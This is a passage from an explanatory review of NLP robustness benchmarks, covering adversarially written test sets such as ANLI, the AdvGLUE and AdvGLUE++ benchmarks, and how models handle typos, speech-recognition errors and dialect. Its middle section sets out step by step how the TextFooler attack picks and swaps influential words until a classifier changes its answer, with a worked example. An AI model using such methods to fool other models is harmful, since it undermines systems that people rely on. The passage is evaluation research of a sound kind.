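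Developers who train on adversarial examples should mix them with ordinary ones. When Bartolo and colleagues trained RoBERTa only on questions written to fool it, its F1 on SQuAD was 72.1, compared with 82.8 after training on the same number of SQuAD questions. Adding the adversarial questions to the full SQuAD training set did not lower F1 on SQuAD.

### Different without being better

A set of one model's errors can rank other models wrongly. If the test contains only questions that model A got wrong, then model B's score is

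score(B) = 1 − (questions that both A and B get wrong) / (questions that A gets wrong).

As an invented example, suppose that three models answer the same 1,000 questions, and that A's 200 errors become the new test.

| Model | Errors on all 1,000 | Errors shared with A | Score on the new test |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 200 | 200 | 0% |
| B | 200 | 50 | 75% |
| C | 100 | 90 | 55% |

Model C makes half as many errors as model B but scores 20 points lower, because model A also makes most of C's errors. Bowman and Dahl (2021), in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, warned that such tests encourage researchers to build models that are "different without being better". A team could even raise its score by not training on the text that A learned from, so that its model makes different mistakes.

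Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, looked for this effect in 18 pretrained transformers. In most of their experiments, software selected the hard examples instead of people writing them. They trained many simple classifiers on a model's internal representations of a dataset and removed the examples that the classifiers usually got right. When they filtered MNLI with the strongest model, no model scored above 45% on the remaining examples. Almost every model fell several places in the ranking when its own representations were used for the filtering, and none rose. Filtering with stronger models also left more examples on which human annotators had disagreed, so the rankings came to depend on the most disputed labels.

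There is less evidence on human-written questions. After training on SNLI and MNLI, most models scored at about chance on ANLI's second and third rounds, while RoBERTa Large, the model the workers had tried to fool, scored well below chance. The largest DeBERTa models, which were stronger overall, scored above chance. Phang and colleagues drew no strong conclusion because only two of the 18 models tested were ones that workers had tried to fool.

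Bowman and Dahl also objected that keeping only the questions a model gets wrong removes skills the model already has from the test, although these are still part of the task. A later model could lose one of those skills without any effect on its score. They preferred large, carefully labelled test sets that cover the whole task, but these are expensive to build for accurate models. They estimated that detecting an improvement from 98% to 98.1% takes about a hundred times as many examples as detecting one from 80% to 81%.

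Kiela and colleagues accepted much of this criticism. They agreed that adversarial collection can produce unnatural text, and that nobody can guarantee a fair test of models that don't exist yet. They proposed having workers write against several different kinds of model at once, continuing to score new models on every earlier round, and using ordinary test sets as well. They assumed that the mistakes of a group of good models reflect the limits of the technology closely enough to be useful for testing later models. They also thought the extra cost was reasonable if the tests stayed useful for longer. An ANLI example cost about $1.00 to write and check, compared with $0.64 for MNLI and $0.50 for SNLI.

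The two sides disagree less about live testing. Bowman and Dahl thought occasional competitions could be useful for measuring how hard it is to fool each of several systems. Such a comparison is fairer than testing every system on a fixed set of one system's errors, because people look for each system's own weaknesses. The measure resembles the error rate that Dynabench was meant to track. However, most later papers used ANLI as a fixed test, and Adversarial GLUE reused some ANLI items.

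### Later models on ANLI

ANLI stayed difficult for several years, including for models that were not used in writing its questions. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), smaller versions of GPT-3 did no better than guessing. On the third round, the largest version, given some solved examples, closed almost half the gap between guessing and the best fine-tuned model. *Using DeepSpeed and Megatron to Train Megatron-Turing NLG 530B* (2022) reports second-round accuracy of 34% to 35% for GPT-3 and 37% to 40% for a model three times its size.

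*Lost in Inference* (2024) found ANLI challenging even for Llama 3.1 405B, the largest of the six models it tested, and found almost no sign that the models had benefited from seeing the test items during training. Llama 3.1 405B is now more than two years old, so this result is weak evidence about the leading models of late 2026. Researchers still use ANLI to test much smaller models. For example, *Dispersion Loss Counteracts Embedding Condensation and Improves Generalization in Small Language Models* (2026) includes ANLI's second round among its benchmarks.

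Some of ANLI's labels are also out of date. In one first-round hypothesis, *Toolbox Murders* "is both 41 years old and 15 years old". Two films have that title, one from 1978 and one from 2004, so the correct label in 2019 was entailment. A model that calculates the films' ages from today's date will be marked wrong.

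## What does a score on Adversarial GLUE mean?

Adversarial GLUE, or AdvGLUE, is a 2021 benchmark made mostly of texts that algorithms altered to fool language models. Leading models of the time scored 32 to 52 points lower on it than on GLUE. The researchers kept most of the altered examples only if they had already fooled a set of BERT and RoBERTa models, so the scores don't show how often a model makes mistakes on ordinary text.

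### How an automatic attack chooses its words

TextFooler, which Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019), in *Is BERT Really Robust?*, introduced, is one of the attacks behind AdvGLUE. It needs no access to the inside of a model, only the probabilities that the model returns for each text. It works in four steps:

1. Delete each word in turn and record how far the probability of the right label falls. For a text X with label Y, the importance of a word w is I(w) = F_Y(X) − F_Y(X without w), where F_Y is the model's probability for Y. If the deletion changes the model's answer, the rise in the new answer's probability counts too.
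2. Take the most important word, ignoring words such as "the", and find up to 50 near-synonyms, meaning words with similar embeddings. Discard any that are a different part of speech.
3. Try each candidate in the sentence. Discard it if a separate model, which compares whole sentences, rates the result as too unlike the original.
4. If any remaining candidate changes the model's answer, keep the one that leaves the sentence most similar, and stop. Otherwise keep the one that lowers the model's confidence most, and move on to the next word.

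Suppose a classifier assigns a 97% probability that the review "The plot is tedious and the acting is dull" is negative. Removing "tedious" lowers that probability to 80%, and removing "dull" lowers it to 85%, so the attack starts with "tedious". Replacing "tedious" with "tiresome" lowers the probability to 90%, and replacing it with "lengthy" lowers it to 62%, so the attack keeps "lengthy". It then replaces "dull" with "muted", which lowers the probability to 44%, and the classifier now labels the review positive.

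| Dataset | BERT's accuracy before the attack | After the attack | Share of words changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb film reviews | 90.9% | 13.6% | 6.1% |
| Yelp business reviews | 97.0% | 6.6% | 13.9% |
| MR, short film reviews | 86.0% | 11.5% | 16.7% |
| SNLI | 89.4% | 4.0% | 18.5% |

An LSTM did much worse than BERT on IMDb, with its accuracy falling from 89.8% to 0.3%. The damage comes from targeting influential words. When Jin and colleagues changed the same share of words in the short film reviews but picked them at random, BERT still scored 68.3%.

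### When a swapped word changes the meaning

In the invented example, "The plot is lengthy and the acting is muted" is no longer clearly negative. Each swap was small, but the attack favours swaps that most affect the classifier's output, and these are often the ones that most change the sentence's meaning.

Jin and colleagues found errors of this kind in their own examples. Because many words have several senses, "One man shows the ransom money to the other" became "One man testify the ransom money to the other". NLI is especially sensitive to word substitutions. If the premise mentions a kid running, replacing "kid" with "girl" in the hypothesis changes the correct label from entailment to neutral. Jin and colleagues still judged most examples sound, because people gave the original and altered versions the same label for 92% of short film reviews and 85% of SNLI pairs.

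Later checks were less favourable. In *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) argued that people may call two sentences similar just because they share most of their words. Instead, they asked people to rate whether the changes preserved the meaning, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). TextFooler's examples averaged 3.28, below 4 ("agree"). In one example, "a riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" became "a baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike". BERT's prediction changed from positive to negative, but many readers would also call the new sentence negative.

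*How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (2023) reports a larger study, in which 378 adults judged the sentiment of texts from nine word-based attacks. They correctly labeled 88.78% of the originals and 71.86% of the altered texts. The difference was not significant for four of the attacks, so the problem depends on the attack method.

Morris and colleagues then tightened TextFooler's limits on word and sentence similarity until people agreed, on average, that its edits preserved meaning, and added a grammar checker. The attack's success rate is the share of correctly classified texts for which it finds an edit that changes the model's answer. This rate fell from 86.6% to 10.6% on the short film reviews and from 95.1% to 14.8% on MNLI. The stricter limits probably also blocked some harmless swaps, so the lower figures may understate how often a valid attack exists. Still, the drop shows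 that a success rate means little without a standard for what counts as a valid edit. For example, TextFooler had appeared to beat an older attack, but the older attack's search worked slightly better when both had to obey the same limits.

People also find it difficult to make valid word swaps. In *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification* (2021), participants made the classifier mislabel 49% of texts when they had to preserve the sentiment and keep the text natural.

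### How AdvGLUE was built

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021) built *Adversarial GLUE* as a common test because researchers had been measuring robustness with different attacks. They applied 14 attack methods to five GLUE tasks: sentiment (SST-2), duplicate questions (QQP), two NLI datasets (MNLI and RTE), and QNLI, which asks whether a sentence contains the answer to a question.

| Methods | Example | Test examples |
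|---|---|---|
| Five word-level attacks, including TextFooler | "matching" becomes "mathcing" | 2,546 |
| Three attacks that rephrase or restructure a sentence | "Can I learn MMA at the age of 26?" becomes "You can learn MMA at 24?" | 672 |
| Two rules that add distracting text | A hypothesis ends with "and true is true" | 1,013 |
| Four sources of human-written examples or templates, including ANLI and CheckList | "I think this movie is perfect, but I used to think it was annoying" | 747 |

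The word-level attacks differ mainly in how they alter words. TextBugger makes typos, BERT-ATTACK uses BERT to predict words that fit the context, and SememePSO finds substitutes in a database of word meanings. Another attack combines several of these approaches.

Wang and colleagues ran the word-level and rephrasing attacks on GLUE's development examples. Each attack targeted BERT, RoBERTa or an ensemble of RoBERTa models, and the results went through three filters:

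1. **Transfer.** An example that fooled one target had to fool the other two as well.
2. **Similarity.** Word-level examples could change at most 15% of the words. For the rephrasing attacks, the researchers kept the examples that an automatic measure rated closest to the originals.
3. **Human agreement.** Five crowd workers labelled each remaining example. At least four had to agree, and their label had to match the original one.

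Wang and colleagues exempted the distracting additions and human-written examples from these filters because they considered both valid already. About 65% of the test set therefore went through the full procedure.

### What the filters removed

On SST-2, TextFooler's success rate was 95.38% before filtering and 8.97% after. The table shows how many of 100 successful attacks on SST-2 remain after each filter, for TextFooler and TextBugger, the typo attack.

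| What happened to the example | TextFooler | TextBugger |
|---|---|---|
| Did not fool the other target models | 63.6 | 64.9 |
| Changed too many words | 11.1 | 22.4 |
| Fewer than four workers agreed on a label | 10.6 | 2.3 |
| Workers agreed on a different label | 5.4 | 0.5 |
| Kept | 9.4 | 10.0 |

The AdvGLUE paper's own breakdown does not support the claim in its summary that around 90% of the generated examples change the meaning or mislead people. That figure attributes every discarded example to an invalid edit, but most of TextFooler's examples were discarded because they failed to fool a second or third model, which has no bearing on whether their labels were right. Jin and colleagues had also found that many attacks are specific to one model. An LSTM correctly classified 85.1% of the IMDb examples that had fooled BERT.

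Validity was still a serious problem. About 25 of the 100 TextFooler examples reached the crowd workers, who rejected 16 of them, or 63%. They rejected only 22% of the TextBugger examples they saw, probably because readers can mentally correct a typo but can't recover a replaced word. The transfer filter may have raised both rejection rates, because an edit that really reverses the meaning should change every good model's answer and is therefore more likely to pass.

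Some doubtful examples remain in AdvGLUE. The question about learning MMA (mixed martial arts) at 26 was originally paired with one about learning it at 24, so the two were not duplicates. The attack changed the first question to "You can learn MMA at 24?", which gave the two nearly the same meaning, but AdvGLUE still labels them as different. The target models classified them as duplicates, which looks right.

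The paper's figures for human accuracy, which average between 85% and 92% for the five tasks, do not establish how common such errors are. Wang and colleagues compared one randomly chosen worker's answer with the majority answer. They kept only examples on which at least four of five workers agreed, so the expected score was at least 80% no matter how odd the text was.

### How models scored in 2021

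| Model | GLUE, same five tasks | AdvGLUE | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT Large | 85.76 | 33.68 | 52.08 |
| ELECTRA Large | 93.16 | 41.69 | 51.47 |
| RoBERTa Large | 91.44 | 50.21 | 41.23 |
| T5 Large | 90.39 | 56.82 | 33.57 |
| ALBERT XXLarge | 91.87 | 59.22 | 32.65 |
| DeBERTa Large | 92.67 | 60.86 | 31.81 |

GLUE scores were a poor guide to how models ranked on AdvGLUE. ELECTRA had the highest score on GLUE but the second lowest on AdvGLUE, where it answered only 23.03% of the RTE examples correctly, although that task has only two labels. Most models did worse on the human-written examples than on the word-level attacks. For example, DeBERTa scored 74.87% on typos and 65.07% on TextFooler's word substitutions, but 22.80% on the human-written examples from ANLI.

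Methods designed to make models more robust helped little. Two of them, FreeLB and SMART, expose a model during training to small, harmful changes in its word embeddings. FreeLB raised RoBERTa's AdvGLUE average from 50.21 to 50.47 and SMART raised it to 53.71, while a third method, InfoBERT, lowered it to 46.04. SMART's gain depended on RTE, a task with only 304 test examples. SMART raised RoBERTa's RTE score from 45.39% to 70.39%, and without that task RoBERTa's average would have fallen by about two points. SMART also lowered BERT's average by about three points.

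Training directly on TextFooler's output did not solve the problem either. Jin and colleagues expanded BERT's training data with examples that had fooled it, then attacked the new model. Accuracy under attack on short film reviews rose from 11.5% to 18.7%.

### Neither an ordinary error rate nor a worst case

For every 100 SST-2 sentences that the target models classified correctly, TextFooler produced about nine examples that passed all of AdvGLUE's filters. DeBERTa got about 35% of AdvGLUE's TextFooler examples wrong, averaged over the tasks. If the same rate held on SST-2, TextFooler's edits would cause it to misclassify about three sentences in 100. DeBERTa's AdvGLUE score of 60.86 therefore does not mean that it would misclassify four texts in ten if users made typos or chose unusual synonyms.

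An AdvGLUE score measures how often a model shares mistakes that several BERT and RoBERTa models have in common. It is not a worst case, because an attacker who can query DeBERTa, for example, could run TextFooler against it directly and find edits that suit its particular weaknesses.

Using examples that fooled BERT Large and RoBERTa Large favours models unlike those two, just as tests that people wrote to fool a single model favoured models unlike it. Even new copies of the same models benefited. When Wang and colleagues retrained BERT Large and RoBERTa Large with different random seeds, the new copies correctly answered 42% and 57% of the TextFooler examples, all of which had fooled the originals. Some of the errors were therefore specific to particular training runs.

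Wang and colleagues replied that the transfer filter selects weaknesses common to many designs, and noted that ELECTRA scored below RoBERTa although no attack had targeted it. This is fair evidence that some weaknesses are shared, but ELECTRA's deficit comes entirely from the two NLI datasets, and it matched or beat RoBERTa on the other three tasks. The lead of T5, ALBERT and DeBERTa is harder to interpret, because it could come from real robustness or from dissimilarity to the target models. DeBERTa's lead probably reflects real robustness at least in part. It scored 52.06% on the number problems from Naik and colleagues' stress test, compared with RoBERTa's 28.35%, and that test predates RoBERTa, so it could not have been designed against it.

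### AdvGLUE++ and newer models

AdvGLUE was built from the mistakes of BERT and RoBERTa, so it may be too easy for later models with different weaknesses. *DecodingTrust* (2023) reports that GPT-4 scored 78.18% on AdvGLUE without training on its tasks, while the best leaderboard entry had 65.77%. The paper therefore introduced AdvGLUE++, which applies five word-level attacks to three small open chat models, Alpaca, Vicuna and StableVicuna. These models generate their answers as text, so the attacks search for edits that make the right answer a less likely continuation of the prompt.

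| Test | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| AdvGLUE | 67.37 | 78.18 |
| AdvGLUE++, written against Alpaca | 49.23 | 55.64 |
| AdvGLUE++, written against Vicuna | 50.42 | 58.99 |
| AdvGLUE++, written against StableVicuna | 59.73 | 63.34 |

*DecodingTrust* concludes that both models remain vulnerable to strong attacks. Some of the examples support this, such as one where GPT-4 changed its answer about the sentiment of a text when "skilled" replaced "experienced".

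The low averages are weaker evidence, because the paper describes no check by crowd workers like the one for AdvGLUE. On duplicate questions edited to fool Alpaca, GPT-4 scored 23.14% and GPT-3.5 scored 24.62%, both far below the 50% expected from guessing. GPT-4 scored 92.18% on AdvGLUE's duplicate questions. It is more likely that many of the edits changed the correct answer than that edits aimed at a much weaker model misled GPT-4 three times in four. Replacing one word in one of two matching questions can easily give it a different meaning, so the two no longer match.

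GPT-4's AdvGLUE average barely changed when its instructions warned that someone might have altered the text. With the warning, it was 78.41%. Rewriting the text first may help weaker models a little. In *On Adversarial Robustness and Out-of-Distribution Robustness of Large Language Models*, Yang, Tab and colleagues (2024) report that Llama 2 7B's accuracy on a sample of AdvGLUE++ rose from 44.1% to 51.7% when a language model corrected the text before classification.

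*aiXamine* (Deniz, Popovic and colleagues, 2025) ran both tests on models from early 2025. It used 576 AdvGLUE examples, apparently from the public development set, so its scores are not directly comparable with those from the hidden test set. The first two columns below show the averages of its published scores for the five tasks.

| Model | AdvGLUE | AdvGLUE++ | AdvGLUE++, duplicate questions | AdvGLUE++, RTE |
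|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Chat | 76.8 | 57.6 | 45.5 | 43.1 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 75.6 | 55.8 | 49.8 | 47.8 |
| Grok 3 | 74.8 | 55.2 | 48.8 | 46.6 |
| GPT-4o | 71.1 | 54.1 | 48.9 | 46.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 68.3 | 46.6 | 50.1 | 45.2 |

On the last two tasks, four leading models from different companies scored within five points of one another and no better than guessing. Llama 3.1 8B, a far smaller model, did about as well. The same five models scored between 81% and 91% on AdvGLUE's version of RTE, where crowd workers had checked most of the labels. If the AdvGLUE++ labels were mostly right, the stronger models should have scored clearly higher than Llama 3.1 8B, so wrong labels probably account for much of the apparent failure. The other tasks separate the models better. On sentiment, for example, Grok 3 scored 80.5% and Llama 3.1 8B scored 59.8%.

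The lowest scores in the study probably have another cause, the format of the models' answers. A version of Qwen2.5 14B trained on the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1 scored exactly 0% on AdvGLUE's RTE and sentiment examples, where random guessing would score about 50%. Deniz and colleagues told the models to answer with exactly "yes" or "no", or "positive" or "negative", and then used software to search each response for that label. A score of zero therefore suggests that the model answered in a form the software did not recognise, and is weak evidence of how it handles altered words.

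## How do models cope with typos, dialect and other everyday variation?

AdvGLUE's typos came from an algorithm that searched for edits that fool a model. Accidental typos do much less harm. RoBERTa lost about one point of F1 on reading-comprehension questions that people had retyped, and about ten times as much when the questions contained speech-recognition errors. Newer models still lose accuracy when typos are frequent, especially on reasoning tasks. Dialect is a separate problem because it has its own grammatical rules. In late 2024, dialect still slightly reduced the accuracy of the strongest reasoning model researchers tested.

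### What one wrong letter does to the input

BERT's tokeniser, the program that turns text into tokens, looks up each word in a fixed vocabulary. If the word is missing, the tokeniser takes the longest piece it can find from the start of the word, then does the same with what remains. *Noisy Text Data* (Kumar, Makhija and Gupta, 2020) and *Adv-BERT* (Sun, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2020) give examples of such splits.

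| Word in the text | Tokens that BERT receives |
|---|---|
| communicates | communicate, s |
| nature | nature |
| natuee | nat, ue, e |
| inspird (for "inspire") | ins, pi, rd |
| robustnesss | robust, ness, s |

When a tokenizer splits "communicates" in two, it does little harm because both pieces keep their usual meaning. But it splits the typo "natuee" into three pieces unrelated to "nature". An extra letter at the end of a word often leaves the earlier pieces intact, which may be why Sun and colleagues found that inserted letters did the least damage and letters typed with the wrong key did the most.

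Kumar and colleagues replaced randomly chosen characters with their neighbours on the keyboard. BERT's F1 on SST-2's film reviews fell from 0.89 to 0.80 with 5% of characters changed, and to 0.70 with 10% changed. These error rates are high, since if every letter has a 5% chance of being wrong, a five-letter word has a 1 − 0.95⁵ ≈ 23% chance of containing a mistake. They also corrupted the training data, so the drops in F1 reflect both poorer training and harder test texts.

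The damage a typo does depends on which word contains it. Sun and colleagues ranked the words in each review by how strongly a small change to the word's representation would affect BERT's error. One typo in the most influential word lowered accuracy from 92.9% to 69.0%, compared with 86.1% for a random word and 91.7% for the least influential word. The figure for random words overstates the effect of accidental typos, because the procedure tried several typos of the chosen word and stopped when one changed BERT's answer. Typos did more damage in questions than in reviews, and a single typo in a random word of a SQuAD question cut BERT's F1 from 88.2 to 60.5.

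People tend to overlook the typos that most impair BERT's performance. Sun and colleagues gave ten readers three seconds per sentence to spot any mistake. The readers noticed a mistake in about 41 sentences out of 100 when each sentence had up to five typos in its least influential words, compared with 19 when the typos were in the most influential words. Readers notice a misspelt "it" or "the" more readily, but these words have little effect on how BERT classifies a review.

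### Correcting the spelling first

Pruthi, Dhingra and Lipton (2019), in *Combating Adversarial Misspellings with Robust Word Recognition*, tested a worst case in which an attacker may change one letter inside one word of a review. The attacker tries every permitted edit until one changes the classifier's answer. One edit lowered BERT's accuracy from 90.3% to 45.8%, and a second lowered it to 24.6%. The edits kept each word's first and last letters, because people can usually read a word whose middle letters are jumbled. In a small check, the sentiment was still clear in 48 of 50 altered reviews.

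Pruthi and colleagues' defence is a separate network that predicts the intended words before the classifier receives the text. Its input for each word is the first letter, the last letter and an unordered collection of the letters in between, so "beautiful" and "beuatiful" produce the same input. They compared three fallbacks for words the network doesn't recognise.

| Fallback for unrecognised words | Words wrong after correction | Sensitivity | BERT's accuracy after a one-letter attack |
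|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the word as typed | 10.2% | 30.3% | 68.0% |
| Ask a second network trained on more text | 6.9% | 14.7% | 73.0% |
| Replace it with a neutral word such as "a" | 10.6% | 11.3% | 75.0% |

The best corrector did not give the best protection. Pruthi and colleagues explain this by sensitivity, which they define as

sensitivity = average over sentences of (distinct inputs that reach the classifier / misspellings tried).

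If an attacker tries 20 misspellings of a word and the corrector turns them into only two different outputs, sensitivity is 2/20, or 10%, and the attacker has two chances to mislead the classifier instead of 20. Replacing unknown words with "a" leaves the attacker few options, but it loses information and lowered accuracy on unaltered reviews to 88.3%. Training BERT on examples that had fooled it was much less effective against attacks, with an accuracy of 47.0%.

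Reading text letter by letter means a typo changes one letter instead of replacing a whole word with unrelated pieces, but Pruthi and colleagues found that it made an LSTM more vulnerable to attack. Under attack, an LSTM that read whole words fell from 79.2% to 58.6%, while one that read only characters fell from 70.3% to 32.6%. Most misspellings become the same "unknown word" token in the word-based model, whereas each is a new input to the character-based model, so the attacker has more ways to change its prediction. This disadvantage matters less when typos aren't chosen to fool the model. *CharBERT* (2020) added character information to BERT's usual tokens. On its misspelling tests, BERT's performance dropped by more than 30%, and CharBERT's dropped the least of the four systems compared.

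### Do artificial errors predict real ones?

Researchers call misspellings synthetic when software makes them and natural when they occur in real writing. *Misspellings in Natural Language Processing* (2025) adds a hybrid kind, where software takes misspellings from a list of common human errors and inserts them into clean sentences. CheckList's typo tests and most of the results above use synthetic errors, which are easy to generate but may differ from real ones in number and kind.

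Ravichander, Dalmia and colleagues (2021), in *NoiseQA*, compared the two directly. They took 1,190 SQuAD questions, left the passages unchanged, and produced errors from three sources:

- **Keyboards.** Software replaced a letter with its neighbour in about a quarter of the words. For the natural version, three people retyped the questions without being able to see what they had typed.
- **Speech recognition.** A synthetic voice read the questions to Google's speech recogniser. Three people also recorded them.
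- **Translation.** Software translated the questions into German and back. The natural version started from professional translations into German, which Google's system turned back into English.

| F1 on the questions | BERT, synthetic | BERT, natural | RoBERTa, synthetic | RoBERTa, natural |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keyboard | 73.6 | 81.8 | 77.0 | 83.4 |
| Speech recognition | 77.0 | 67.1 | 81.4 | 73.6 |
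| Translation from German | 79.1 | 80.0 | 80.9 | 82.1 |

Without errors, BERT scored 84.7 and RoBERTa 84.4. The synthetic tests greatly overstated the loss from typing errors, because the software corrupted about 25% of the words and people only about 9%. They also greatly understated the loss from speech recognition errors, because a recogniser transcribes a clear synthetic voice more accurately than a human one. Google's system got 17% of words wrong for the synthetic voice and 31% for the human recordings.

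The synthetic tests ranked the models correctly. RoBERTa beat BERT for all three sources, as it did in the natural tests, although BERT was slightly ahead on clean questions. BiDAF and an extension of it were far behind throughout. BiDAF also takes characters as input, but its score fell slightly more than BERT's on natural typos.

The natural keyboard test has limits. The typists could not see and correct their typos, whereas people normally catch some of them. On the other hand, the typists were copying correctly spelt questions, so the test contains few mistakes that come from not knowing how to spell a word.

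Some of the drop in BERT's score on spoken questions was easy to reverse. Speech recognisers usually omit punctuation, and removing it from clean questions lowered BERT's F1 by 5.1 points. Adding a question mark to each transcribed question raised F1 by 6.5 points. Training BERT on synthetic speech errors as well as clean questions raised its score on the human recordings from 67.1 to 75.9. Translation losses varied by language, and BERT scored only 71.0 on questions translated from Thai.

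### Typos and informal wording in newer models

Large language models cope with occasional typos well enough that researchers now test them on harder tasks. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning*, put a one-letter error into 10% of the words in four sets of questions on reading, common sense and school mathematics.

| Average accuracy | Clean | Wrong keys | Swapped letters |
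|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 87.8% | 79.8% | 81.8% |
| GPT-5.4, reasoning off | 90.8% | 81.5% | 85.8% |
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning effort | 90.5% | 75.8% | 81.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 69.6% | 55.0% | 53.9% |

GPT-5.4 lost about as much as GPT-4o, and extra reasoning made the loss larger. Adding "um" or "you know" to the questions had almost no effect on the smaller models, so longer or less formal text was not the cause. Zhu and colleagues blame the tokeniser, as Kumar and colleagues did for BERT. In most of the models they examined, the fragments of a misspelt word also received a disproportionate share of attention, the weighting that sets how much each token influences the others.

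The size of these losses is uncertain. On mathematics problems with swapped letters, Llama 3.1 8B's score fell from 69.8% to 42.0% in the main experiment, but only from 69.4% to 68.2% in a control experiment at the same error rate. Zhu and colleagues also trace most failures on these problems to damaged numbers. If the software turned 15 into 51, the problem has a different right answer and no reader could recover the original, so an answer marked wrong may be correct. Word substitutions caused the same difficulty in AdvGLUE.

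Typos still hurt models in other recent tests, though these also use artificial errors at high rates. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) put typos in every second, third or fourth word of legal questions, to imitate how people without a lawyer might write them. All three models it tested did worse, but the paper calls its evidence preliminary. *Quantifying and Mitigating Korean Jamo-Level Typographical Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2026) altered the individual letters that make up each written Korean syllable. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Qwen3-235B both lost more accuracy from this than from missing spaces.

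Realistic typos depend on the language and how people type it. *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* (2025) generates typos from each language's keyboard layout, and people judged them more natural than random edits. Someone typing Chinese often spells out the sound of a word and may get the wrong character, an error with no English equivalent. *Evaluating the Robustness of Japanese LLMs to IME-Related and Typographical Errors* (2026) notes that most robustness studies still focus on English.

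In medicine, the way a patient writes can affect a model's advice as well as its accuracy. *The MedPerturb Dataset* (2025) changed the patient's gender, the writing style or the format in descriptions of medical cases, then compared the treatment choices of models and clinicians. Models changed their recommendations more than clinicians did when gender or style changed and the clinical content stayed the same. The paper acknowledges that some rewording may have hidden or played down clinical details, which could justify different advice. *From Fuzzy Speech to Medical Insight* (2025), however, cites case studies in which ChatGPT suggested correct diagnoses from informal descriptions of symptoms on social media. A model may recognise the illness and still recommend a different treatment because of how the patient wrote.

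### Rewriting benchmarks in dialect

A typo is a mistake that its writer would correct, whereas "He don't have no camera" is grammatical in African American English. It follows the dialect's rule of negative concord, in which a second negative word reinforces the first instead of cancelling it. About 33 million people speak African American English, which many papers call African American Vernacular English (AAVE).

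*VALUE* (Ziems, Chen and colleagues, 2022) turned such rules into software that rewrites seven GLUE tasks. It took 11 features of the dialect from linguistic research. For each feature, a program checks a sentence's grammar and changes the sentence only where the rule applies.

| Feature | Standard American English | African American English |
|---|---|---|
| Omitted "be" | We are better than before | We better than before |
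| Uninflected verb | She studies linguistics | She study linguistics |
| Negative concord | He doesn't have a camera | He don't have no camera |
| "Been" for the distant past | He ate a long time ago | He been ate |

The program also replaces words using a list of 1,988 pairs, such as "with" and "wit", that the researchers learned from tweets and checked by hand. Dialect speakers from Atlanta helped design the review of the grammatical changes. They pointed out that a sentence can be grammatical but awkward to say in company, so the review covered grammar and social acceptability separately. Three speakers judged each of 2,556 sentence pairs. For the ten features they reviewed, a majority accepted 91% to 98% of the changes, but all three agreed on only 58% to 85%. Speakers then approved or rewrote sentences to make a second, more reliable test set.

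RoBERTa, trained on standard GLUE, scored only slightly lower on the rewritten versions of most tasks. On film reviews, its accuracy fell from 94.6% to 92.4% on the software's version and 92.0% on the speakers' version. The error rate on the speakers' version was still nearly 50% higher than on the original, 8.0% instead of 5.4%. On the speakers' version of MNLI, accuracy fell from 83.6% to 82.1%, and on the small RTE dataset it rose slightly. Training on both the standard and rewritten data raised accuracy on the speakers' version of the film reviews to 93.2%.

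Negative concord caused some of the MNLI errors. When the program added it to a hypothesis that RoBERTa had classified correctly, the answer became wrong 6.9% of the time, and in about two-thirds of those cases the new answer was "contradiction". Annotation artifacts in NLI data probably explain this. A model that has learned to treat "no" as a sign of contradiction will make more mistakes on a dialect that uses "no" more often.

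### Losses by dialect

*Multi-VALUE* (Ziems, Held and colleagues, 2022) extended the method to 50 dialects of English with 189 rules. The rules come from a database in which linguists recorded how common each feature is in each variety. The software always applies obligatory features, applies rare ones 30% of the time, and applies those in between 60% of the time. It changes grammar but not vocabulary.

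They rewrote the questions in CoQA, a dataset of conversations about a passage, and left the passages in standard English. The table gives F1 for RoBERTa Base.

| Dialect of the questions | Trained on standard English | Trained on a mixture of dialect features |
|---|---|---|
| Standard American | 81.8 | 80.6 |
| Chicano | 81.5 | 80.5 |
| Appalachian | 79.1 | 80.4 |
| Urban African American | 76.6 | 80.0 |
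| Indian | 76.1 | 79.7 |
| Colloquial Singapore | 68.8 | 78.5 |

Models' scores fell most on the dialects whose grammar differs most from standard American English. Training on rewritten questions recovered most of the loss but lowered scores on standard English by 1.2 points. Dialect also affected tasks other than reading comprehension. When T5 turned questions into database queries, its accuracy fell from 71.7% to 62.9% for Indian English and 60.7% for Singapore English.

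The loss for Singapore English is the largest but has the least direct support from speakers. The 72 people who checked the rules spoke ten dialects, but not Singapore English, and only one spoke Urban African American English. The check for Indian English is better because speakers corrected the rewritten questions. RoBERTa scored 77.7 on their version and 76.1 on the software's, so the rules had somewhat exaggerated the loss. But because the speakers were editing the software's output, this comparison can't reveal dialect features that the rules leave out.

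### Reasoning questions reworded by speakers

For *Assessing Dialect Fairness and Robustness of Large Language Models in Reasoning Tasks*, Lin, Mao and colleagues (2024) hired 13 speakers of African American English, rather than using rules, to reword 1,216 questions about programming, mathematics, logic and planning. Other speakers checked that the new questions sounded natural, and people who did not speak the dialect checked that no essential information was lost.

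| Model, late 2024 | Standard English | African American English |
|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 89.2% | 86.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 86.5% | 81.0% |
| GPT-4o | 83.2% | 71.6% |
| GPT-4o, told to think step by step | 82.6% | 78.4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 66.3% | 59.9% |

About 80% of GPT-4o's 11.6-point loss comes from the 240 planning questions, where its accuracy fell from 78.3% to 31.2%. It lost at most five points on each of the other three kinds of question. Step-by-step instructions raised its planning score on the dialect questions to 66.2%, so it could evidently understand many of the questions it had got wrong. The strongest model, o1-preview, reasons before it answers and lost much less, which suggests that better reasoning helps with dialect even though it did not help GPT-5.4 with typos.

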